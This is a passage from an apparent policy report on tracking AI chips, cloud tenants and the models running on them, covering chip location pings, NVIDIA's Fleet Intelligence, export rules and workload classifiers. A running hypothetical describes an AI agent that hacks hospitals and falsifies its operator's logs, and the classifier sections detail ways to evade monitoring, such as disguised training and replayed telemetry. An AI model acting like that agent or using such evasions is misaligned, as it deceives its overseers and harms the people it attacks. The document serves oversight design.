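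A smuggler could defeat a badly designed check without extracting anything. Most GPUs can't run the network protocol themselves, so the server's ordinary processor handles it for them. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* says this processor must only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. If the processor could answer the timed pings by itself, the landmark would be locating the processor, and the GPU could be in another country.

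A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping and storage, before anyone has connected the chip to a network. A smuggled chip can also keep working in a data centre that blocks outside messages. A registry of where each chip should be would show which missing responses need explaining, but somebody would have to investigate them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, is short of money and staff.

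Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check for such cases. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs (one study found a rate of about 0.45% a year), so they know how to remove one. Even an owner who had interfered with the network would find it hard to get a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur by the next day.

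Attackers could also target the landmarks. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give more precise results, but the Chinese authorities could interfere with them.

### From a cheap idea to NVIDIA's own tool

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a system aimed only at smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They assumed it would need a software change on the chips and at most several dozen ordinary servers. Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Avellar and Grunewald give the same range and add up to $1 million for developing the firmware. They consider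 the total low compared with the profits of the big chipmakers, so cost is a weak objection even at the top of the range.

The idea has also been implemented on real chips. Avellar and Grunewald mention a working prototype, which they call rudimentary, on NVIDIA's H100, but they give no accuracy figures for it. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that NVIDIA had built its own version and shown it privately. This optional software used the GPU's confidential computing features and estimated location partly from the delay in communicating with servers run by NVIDIA. Neither account describes a trial against an owner trying to cheat.

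NVIDIA released its monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, as a product for managing data centres, and made it generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). A customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The readings cover power, temperature, chip use, memory and connection errors, and whether firmware and drivers are consistent (NVIDIA, 2026). The customer also gets an inventory of its GPUs across all its sites. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA stresses the tool only monitors and cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour. Jacobs thought the tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since an operator could decline to install it.

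Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that in November 2026 NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies in the region to enrol in its location-tracking tool if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Elsewhere the tool was still voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it.

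On 30 November NVIDIA went further, saying it would require the tool at some non-US neoclouds. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for refusing. It also gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would verify a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

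TecnoAndroid reports that the tool works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but includes cryptographic attestation only on the last two. That leaves out the H100, a Hopper chip. On Hopper chips, an auditor has to trust a program running on a server the owner controls, and a dishonest owner could feed that program false readings.

### How many chips are covered, and how many go missing

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what it has sold. In May, the company said that its own cloud fleet alone has "hundreds of thousands of GPUs".

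Estimates of smuggling are similar in size to the covered fleet but far less certain. CNAS estimated that about 100,000 controlled GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions, according to AI Frontiers. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by a group campaigning for the bill of that name, gives 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion for the same year. Confirmed cases account for much less. C4ADS, a non-profit group cited by Tom's Hardware, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs moving through regional trade routes.

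The same investigation linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed of Singapore. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion, and the company denies wrongdoing. At the campaign group's implied price of $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 90,000 to 130,000 chips. Some of the money presumably went on other equipment, but Megaspeed alone may have bought about as many GPUs as the tool now covers worldwide.

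The tool is also unlikely to reveal smuggling that has already happened, because someone running smuggled GPUs has no reason to enrol them. It is more useful against future smuggling. If a neocloud enrols its chips on delivery and some later stop reporting, NVIDIA and BIS will at least know which chips to ask about.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives a few days later. Cotton's version called for a location verification mechanism on export-controlled AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text unanimously in March 2026.

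The revised text leaves the choice of method more open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provision, which gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with the techniques available at the time. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits qualify. The Commerce Department could therefore comply without requiring any timed pings. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which would give an owner time to prepare. The Super Micro indictment suggests this is a real weakness.

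By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to keep the Act in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

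Opponents argue that a location feature could become a way into the chip. NVIDIA campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Other critics compare the idea with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Trade associations add that nobody has validated the technology at global scale, that some data centres have no outside connection, and that tracking would make American chips harder to sell.

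The campaign group's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a timed ping does not reveal what a chip is doing or let anyone stop it. Offline data centres could use audits, or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips. The group also cites NVIDIA's statement that software-based verification is technically feasible. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says NVIDIA privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, much the same.

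The supporters are right about the ping, because a signed nonce contains no customer data, whereas the Clipper Chip was meant to give access to such data. But they overstate two other points. The group says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring one. A chipmaker could still add one, and a later law could still demand it. The group also promises a location accurate to about 50 miles. The speed of light alone can guarantee that accuracy only if the reply arrives within about half a millisecond, so in most places the figure would depend on calibration, which a private line can defeat.

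Any new firmware could contain flaws, and supporters' reply that chips already have attestation doesn't fully resolve this concern. The added risk is still modest if the new code only signs nonces.

### The agent on leased servers

A location check would have added little in the case of the fine-tuned agent. The neocloud leases its servers openly and knows which data centre they are in. Every GPU would respond on time from a permitted country and pass the check. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* leaves this situation out of its scope, because a system built to catch smuggled hardware has nothing to detect when someone rents a legally obtained chip in a permitted location.

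The check would not lead investigators to the building either. Even a 50-mile radius around a large city can include many data centres, and a hospital that has traced the attack to a network address doesn't know which chips to ping. If the neocloud were outside the United States and used Fleet Intelligence, its inventory might confirm that the GPUs were in their racks and busy. The neocloud would still need its customer records to identify who was renting them.

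## Finding the customer behind a chip in a shared cloud

A cloud company may know a chip's serial number and rack but still have to work out which customer was using the chip at a given time. How hard this is depends mostly on how the company rents out its GPUs.

### How clouds hand out GPUs

Some clouds rent out whole physical servers, usually with eight GPUs each. Each server has one tenant, so the cloud company can identify the tenant from the lease record alone. The tenant installs its own operating system and can read every GPU's serial number. The cloud company often has no software on the machine during the lease, but a small management computer on the motherboard still reports power, temperature and faults, and the network switches count the traffic that leaves.

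With passthrough, where one virtual machine gets a whole GPU, the tenant's driver controls the chip and can read its real identifier. The cloud company's side of the server has no driver for that chip, so the company can't query the chip to find out how busy it is or which programs are using it. Virtual machines can start and stop within minutes, so an investigator needs the history of assignments to find out which one had the GPU at a given time.

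NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide one chip in hardware into as many as seven parts. Each part has its own cores, share of the memory and identifier, but the chip has only one serial number. A serial number and a time can therefore lead to as many as seven different customers. The division also disappears when the server restarts, so the operator needs a record of how it had divided the chip on the day in question.

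NVIDIA's vGPU software can instead share a chip by switching its cores between virtual machines many times a second, while each machine keeps a fixed amount of memory. The tenant sees a virtual GPU and normally can't read the serial number of the real one. The operator sees more than with passthrough, because NVIDIA's software on the host reports how busy each virtual GPU is. But the operator can't tell tenants apart using a timestamp accurate to one second, since all of them may have used the chip within that second.

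This problem mostly doesn't arise with large models, because they need whole chips. A seventh of an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold a model of perhaps eight billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Many AI jobs run in containers, which are packaged programs that share the host's operating system. A scheduler, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, finds servers with free GPUs and starts the containers there. If a chip fails, the scheduler or the job's own software restarts the work, often on other machines. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Because restarts can move work to different chips, a list of the chips a job started on may be out of date within a day.

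| Arrangement | What the tenant sees | What the operator sees | What an investigator could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Every GPU and its serial number | The lease, power use and traffic | One tenant per server |
| Passthrough | The real GPU and its identifier | Which virtual machine has the GPU, power use and traffic | One tenant, if the assignment history survives |
| MIG | One part of a GPU | Who has each part | Up to seven tenants, or one if the part is known |
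| vGPU | A virtual GPU | Who shares the chip, and how busy each share is | Every tenant on the chip at that time |
| Containers | The GPUs given to the job | The job, its account and its running processes | One tenant, if the scheduler's log covers that minute |

The last row applies only when the cloud company runs the scheduler. Tenants often rent whole servers or virtual machines and run their own scheduler on them. The log that connects a job to a chip then belongs to the tenant, and the cloud company may never see it.

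### From a serial number to a person

A regulator who has a serial number and a time needs six records to reach a person.

| From | To | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Server | Hardware inventory, with dates of repairs | Cloud company |
| Server and time | Virtual machine or job | Hypervisor or scheduler log | Cloud company |
| Virtual machine or job | Account | Log of account actions | Cloud company |
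| Account | Paying customer | Contract and bills | Cloud company |
| Paying customer | End customer | Resale contract | Reseller |
| End customer | Person | Staff logins | End customer |

The inventory needs dates because technicians replace faulty GPUs, so a chip in one server today may have been in another in March. Clocks must also agree, or the investigator will look up the wrong tenant on a busy machine.

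Ansari notes that cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and for catching fraud, including chip-hours, the types of accelerator allocated, how the GPUs are networked, power draw and bandwidth. The survey rates this kind of record as deployable now, making it one of the more mature of the twenty mechanisms it covers. Its main weakness is that each cloud company sees only its own machines, and no billing system covers companies that run their own chips.

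The victim of a hack starts from a network address rather than a serial number. Public registers show which company an address belongs to. But many virtual machines can share one outgoing address through a gateway, so the cloud company needs the gateway's log, the port number and an exact time to tell them apart. If the attacker came in through another victim's hijacked computer, the address leads to that computer first, and the investigator needs that victim's logs too.

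### Where the trail goes cold

Operators delete logs, and the records that last longest are the least precise. Kubernetes keeps its event records for one hour by default, unless the operator copies them elsewhere. Amazon's cloud gives customers a 90-day history of account actions unless they pay to keep more. Bills last for years because tax law requires it, but a bill typically shows that an account rented eight H100s in March, not which eight. Slurm's accounting often stores the server and the number of GPUs but not the individual chips. Storing a line of text for every assignment of a chip to a customer costs little, and a rule that made clouds keep these lines for a year or two would probably help tracing more than a new feature in the chip.

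Subleasing is harder to fix. A data centre rents space to a neocloud, which rents servers to a reseller. The reseller sells hours on those servers to a start-up, which sells a finished service to its own users. Each company knows its immediate customer but has commercial reasons not to reveal that customer to its supplier, so the neocloud has records only of the reseller.

When someone uses a stolen account, the scheduler log, the account and the bill can all be accurate and still lead to the company that owns the account instead of the intruder. Login addresses and changes in behaviour may expose the intruder, but following them up is ordinary police work, and the GPU provides no further evidence.

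A customer turned away by one cloud can also spread its work over several clouds or jurisdictions, as Ansari points out. The survey describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each cloud adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That would work within one cloud, but if a customer used 40% of the threshold at each of three clouds, it would exceed the threshold in total and no single cloud would detect it. Catching this needs a shared register of customers, which competitors and some customers would dislike.

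Splitting a workload across sites works very well for running a finished model, because each copy can run by itself. It is less convenient for training, because slow links between the sites hold training back.

### Tracing the agent to the firm

Suppose the neocloud rents the firm four servers, each as one virtual machine with eight GPUs passed through, and the firm runs its own Kubernetes inside them. A hospital finds an unfamiliar network address in its logs, recorded with a port and a time.

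The address belongs to the neocloud, which can find the virtual machine in its gateway log, the server and the serial numbers of eight GPUs in its hypervisor log, and the firm in its account log. If the logs are intact, the lookups could take an hour. The legal requests may take much longer, particularly if the hospital and the neocloud are in different countries. The neocloud doesn't need the chips' serial numbers to trace the virtual machine to the firm. They matter more to someone who later wants proof that a particular machine did the work.

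An investigator can trust the neocloud's records to identify the customer, but should not trust the firm's own records to identify the program until someone has checked them against traffic observed from outside the virtual machines. The Kubernetes log that would show which container sent the traffic is inside those machines, where the agent operates, and the agent has already been falsifying the firm's logs.

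If the agent created its new credentials under the firm's billing account, the neocloud can list those that work on its own systems, along with every machine they started. The agent can't edit that list unless it also breaks into the neocloud. The list won't include credentials for the hospitals and utilities the agent has entered. If the agent used some of its "consulting fees" to open an account at another cloud in a different name, nothing in the neocloud's records would connect that account to the firm's.

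The agent has been active for several weeks, so if the neocloud deletes its gateway logs after 30 days, the investigator may already be unable to trace the earliest break-ins.

### Privacy against tracing

A cloud company can examine its tenants' activity more closely by installing monitoring software on hosts it controls or by reading the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the company cannot read it, and makes the monitoring software much less useful.

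Tenants have good reasons to keep the cloud provider from reading their data. A hospital has legal duties to its patients. An AI developer that rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft is a competitor of its own provider, and an administrator who could inspect the developer's memory could also copy its model weights, as could a hacker or a foreign agent on the cloud's staff. A rule that forced clouds to keep tenants' data readable would make stolen models more common, and a stolen model is about the hardest kind to trace.

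However, the cloud company is often the only outsider that can notice something is wrong. In the case of the agent, the firm's own monitoring has failed, and the developer and the chipmaker see nothing. If protection slows a workload by only a few per cent, as measurements on Blackwell chips suggest, a tenant with something to hide has good reason to switch it on, and will look the same as a bank that uses it out of caution.

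Confidential computing hides what a customer is doing, but it doesn't hide who the customer is, because the records that link a chip to a customer sit outside the virtual machine. The cloud company still knows which account it gave the GPUs to, who pays and how long the job ran.

For facts that lie inside the tenant's protected machine, the proposed compromise is to let the machine attest to only a few of them.

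1. The tenant and the regulator agree on a small, published reporting program, which might count the GPUs in use and the hours they have worked.
2. The tenant starts its virtual machine from an image that includes the program. The processor measures the image and puts the hash in its attestation report.
3. The program creates a key pair inside the protected memory and places a hash of the public key in the report. Intel's and AMD's reports both have a 64-byte field for such data.
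4. The verifier compares the measurement with the published one. It now knows that this key belongs to an unaltered copy of the reporting program.
5. The program signs its few facts at regular intervals, and the cloud company passes them on. Neither of them learns anything else about the job.

If someone later extends the program to collect more data, its hash changes, so the tenant can notice and object. This is an advantage over monitoring by the cloud company, which can collect more without the tenant finding out.

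The second step is the weak point because the processor measures what the machine started with, and a tenant with full control of its operating system could later alter the reporting program or feed it false numbers. The reporting program therefore has to run outside the tenant's control. AMD's SEV-SNP has privilege levels inside a virtual machine that could be used for this, but the tenant would have to accept software that runs with more privilege than its own operating system. A tenant could also start ten virtual machines that each report a harmless total, so the cloud company would still have to add up the totals by account. The hardware's owner could also forge the whole report by attaching a device to the memory modules, as in the TEE.fail attack.

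The scheme would help a little in the case of the agent on the leased servers. If the signed count of GPUs and hours disagreed with the firm's logs, it would show that somebody had falsified the logs. It would not show which model was running, or that the job was an attack on a hospital.

### Identity checks that did not last

Good records help only if the name on the account is real. "Know your customer" rules would require clouds to check who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. Ansari describes checks on a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key staff and its stated purpose, and considers them technically simple for any single cloud.

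President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI sought to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari calls the order a functional precedent for such checks, which is generous because providers never had to carry them out.

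Also in January 2025, the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud providers were in some cases expected under the rule to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, and to apply for a licence if so. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

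Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to China. Narrower measures followed. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

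### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In mid-November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

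The central provision requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement depends on where the customer is based, and the data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described the restriction as one on data centres in the embargoed countries.

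A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

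Several details address the breaks in the record chain.

- **Subleasing.** Access through an intermediary counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them.
- **Split work.** Computing at several sites counts together if the sites share work as a unified whole. Unconnected rentals from rival clouds don't appear to.
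- **Later changes.** A data centre that starts serving a covered customer after its chips have arrived needs a licence from that point, even if it had no part in importing them.
- **Silence.** If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

Data centres already serving covered customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US and its suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

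This is the strongest push yet towards records that identify the end customer, but whether the new control applies depends on the customer's nationality and how many chips they rent. The firm's 32 GPUs, if they are H100s, come to about 4% of the threshold, so even a Chinese firm could rent that many without triggering the control. A firm based in Ohio or Germany could rent any number. The control also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because renting out a chip there doesn't involve exporting it. The Cloud Security Act was aimed at that gap.

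### Whether BIS had the power to do it

BIS bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time sends none of these to the customer, and for that reason BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service. The law firm WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation. The firm considers it unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

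BIS partly answers this by presenting the rule as a condition on what may happen to an exported chip, since export law has long restricted end uses. The argument is fairly persuasive for a new shipment, but less so when a foreign data centre that bought its chips years ago signs a new customer, which BIS now treats as a new transfer of the hardware.

The agency also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal under an existing requirement that applies when a covered company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* sarcastically describes this as a ban that turns out to have existed since 2023, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's position contestable. NVIDIA seems to have applied a similar threshold before the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that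 earlier in November the company told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

On 30 November NVIDIA said that it was implementing the new rules worldwide. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the company also supports legislation to give them statutory authority. Neither that article nor the CBS News report names a bill, but the Remote Access Security Act seems the most likely one. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for the annual defence package, and the Act was not among them. Unless it passes some other way before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and a data centre challenging the rule in court will be able to argue that the rule lacks statutory authority.

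## Working out which model runs on which chips

A cloud company's records can link a chip to a customer, but the customer may run any model on it. The customer's serving software, which loads a model and passes users' requests to it, must keep a list of which chips hold which pieces of the model. That list is stored on the customer's own machines, changes whenever the software starts or stops a copy of the model, and may identify the model only by a name the customer typed into a settings file. Outsiders have no such list, and the arithmetic of large models makes one hard to compile.

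### Why nobody has a lookup table

The weights of a model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single instance of the model needs at least 13 chips (1,000 / 80 = 12.5). An operator would probably use 16, which is two full servers, because the conversations in progress also take up memory. The minimum depends on the chip and on how many bits the operator uses to store each weight.

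| Chip memory | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB (H100) | 25 chips | 13 | 7 |
| 141 GB (H200) | 15 chips | 8 | 4 |
| 192 GB (B200) | 11 chips | 6 | 3 |

The same model might therefore occupy from 3 to 25 chips, so an investigator can't identify the model from the number of chips.

The number of copies also changes with demand. Suppose a company runs 50 copies of the model at night and 200 in the afternoon. At 13 chips per copy, it uses 650 chips at night and 2,600 in the afternoon. It therefore reassigns 1,950 chips twice a day, and a table compiled at noon would be mostly wrong by midnight.

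A single chip can also serve several models. A model with eight billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, so an H100 has room for a handful. Some operators keep one base model in memory with many adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise it for different customers. The software picks an adapter for each request, so two requests that reach the same chip in the same second may get answers from what their senders would regard as different models.

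A usable table would record which model, which version and which part of it each chip held at each moment. The table would be easy enough to store, but getting trustworthy entries is hard, starting with finding a reliable way to name a model.

### Why a hash of the weights is brittle

A hash of the weights file is the obvious way to identify a model, but it matches only exact copies. It no longer matches once an operator fine-tunes the model or changes the file for other ordinary reasons.

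Compressing a model changes its hash. If an operator rounds each weight from 8 bits to 4, the model needs half the memory and behaves much like the original, but the two files have unrelated hashes. Sharding, or splitting a model across chips, causes a similar problem that is easier to solve. A chip that holds one thirteenth of a model can hash only that part, and if the operator splits the model sixteen ways the next day, every piece has a new hash. The developer could publish hashes for the usual ways of splitting the model, or the software could hash the whole file before dividing it.

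Adapters cause the opposite error. They leave the base weights unchanged, so a check that hashes only those weights would still pass the model as the approved one, even if the adapter has turned a harmless assistant into a hacking tool.

A list of banned models' hashes is nearly useless against an evader, who can change one weight in the last decimal place and get a new hash with no noticeable effect on the model. A list of permitted models' hashes is much stronger, because any change gives the file a hash that isn't on the list. But then somebody has to approve every legitimate fine-tune and compressed version, and businesses produce these all the time.

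### Power, traffic and counters

Other methods rely on the chip's behaviour rather than the weights. During training, the chips repeatedly run examples through the model (the forward pass), work out how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and change the weights (the optimiser update). Answering requests takes only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times the energy of running it through a finished model. When training is spread over several servers, the chips also constantly exchange results, which can be seen as network traffic.

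In an early result from 2024, Heim and colleagues reported that classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) identified AI training with 95% accuracy. According to Ansari, the classifiers covered ten kinds of model and relied on power use, network bandwidth and how busy the chips and their memory were. The data came from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, and included no users trying to disguise their workloads. Ansari remarked in an April 2026 survey that no one had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise, but two tests appeared within the next five months.

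*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA's chips already provide, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, each sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, the classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute windows without training. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs answering requests, that error rate would wrongly flag about 300 GPUs at any moment, so a regulator would need to combine readings over a longer time, or set a stricter threshold and miss more real training.

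Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The disguises included slowing the chip's clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining and hiding each bit of training among up to 20 times as much ordinary use. To simulate a regulator facing a new disguise, they left each of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on that family. It was right 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% if the average includes attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

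Those informed attackers were the most dangerous. One ran its own copy of the classifier and switched to other work whenever the copy's estimated probability of training reached 30%. At first, such tactics evaded the classifier up to 94% of the time. After being retrained on some of them, the classifier caught the others between 43% and 87% of the time. Its worst result was on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter, mixed in with ordinary use. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught each of the four disguises of this kind at least 99.6% of the time. The method therefore looks more promising for finding frontier training runs than for finding small fine-tunes.

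All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Software under the operator's control normally collects them, and a dishonest operator could replay readings from an earlier, permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need counters the operator cannot tamper with, signed readings and proof that the right monitoring program is running. A cloud company that rents out whole GPUs would likewise have to get most of the nine readings from the customer it wants to check.

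Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without using the operator's software. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. Training is recognisable because power drops briefly during the optimiser update, when the chip is mostly waiting for memory.

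They also recorded four disguises. When trained on any three, the classifier caught the remaining one at least 99% of the time, with one exception. That was again diluted LoRA, which it caught 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule that looks for the short dip in power raised this to 98% or more, but the researchers wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would catch a new one. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, and at the upper end a run would take more than three times as long.

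The operator can't forge the sensor's readings in software, but an inspector has to get into the building, fit the sensor and keep anyone from interfering with it, probably by staying there. The test also covered a single GPU running each job in a continuous loop, a simpler setting than a busy data centre.

Both tests were designed only to identify a class of work, such as "training" or "answering requests", and many different models can fall into either class. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, a system that makes finer distinctions. It told families of models apart with 87–93% accuracy while the models answered requests, although its profiling tool added 1,200–5,300% to the running time. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network the GPU was running. But a fine-tuned model normally has exactly the same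 structure as its parent, as do thousands of other descendants of a popular open model, so even a perfect reading of the structure would identify only the family.

### Software that reports the weights it loaded

Ordinary attestation leaves out the weights. An attested workload would add them by extending the idea of the small reporting program that counts a tenant's GPUs and hours. Here an approved program, measured in the same way, also loads the model:

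1. The program reads the weights file and computes its hash as it goes.
2. It loads those weights, and any adapter, onto GPUs that have passed their own attestation.
3. It signs a statement containing the hashes, the GPUs' identifiers and the time.
4. The verifier looks the hashes up in a register of models.

The result would be an entry in the missing table, showing that a named file was on named chips at a given time. Delay isn't a serious objection, because hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, and 16 processor cores working on separate parts could cut that to about one minute.

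O'Gara and colleagues describe a wider version, in which hardware helps produce reports on how much computing a job used, which data and training techniques went into it, or which deployments took place, without exposing the model. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a guarantee processor, the proposed second processor sealed in with the AI chip, could also check such claims. These are mostly designs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave monitoring through hardware mechanisms their lowest readiness grade, reserved for ideas without a working prototype.

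The statement has the same weaknesses as the reporting program. The approved program would have to lock out the tenant's own administrators, here so that nobody could change the weights after loading. An owner with physical access to the server could still forge the result.

The hashes of fine-tuned models won't be in the register. A protected training program could help by signing a second statement that it started from the file with hash A and produced the file with hash B. A chain of such statements would connect any descendant of a model to its original developer. The chain would be useful if everyone who fine-tuned a model added to it, and a missing statement would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything.

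The biggest limitation is that operators don't have to use the approved program. On an ordinary server, an operator can load weights with any software, and the chip will run them without producing a statement. Attested workloads therefore suit operators who want to prove what they run, such as a company that has promised a customer or a regulator to run only certain models. As with attestation in general, other operators would have to be penalized for failing to provide statements.

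### Running the answers again

A model's output is also evidence of which model produced it. A verifier with the same weights and input can rerun the request on a trusted machine and compare the outputs.

The difficulty is that machines correctly running the same model can give different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of GPU, its software and how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change the choice of one token (a word or part of a word), and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request to the same model, with no deliberate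 randomness, gave 80 different answers.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof avoids the comparison. The operator supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the computation correctly, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights. But for a model with 13 billion weights, one such system takes 986 seconds per token to prepare its proof, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer. Practical methods therefore accept small differences and try to work out which ones have innocent causes.

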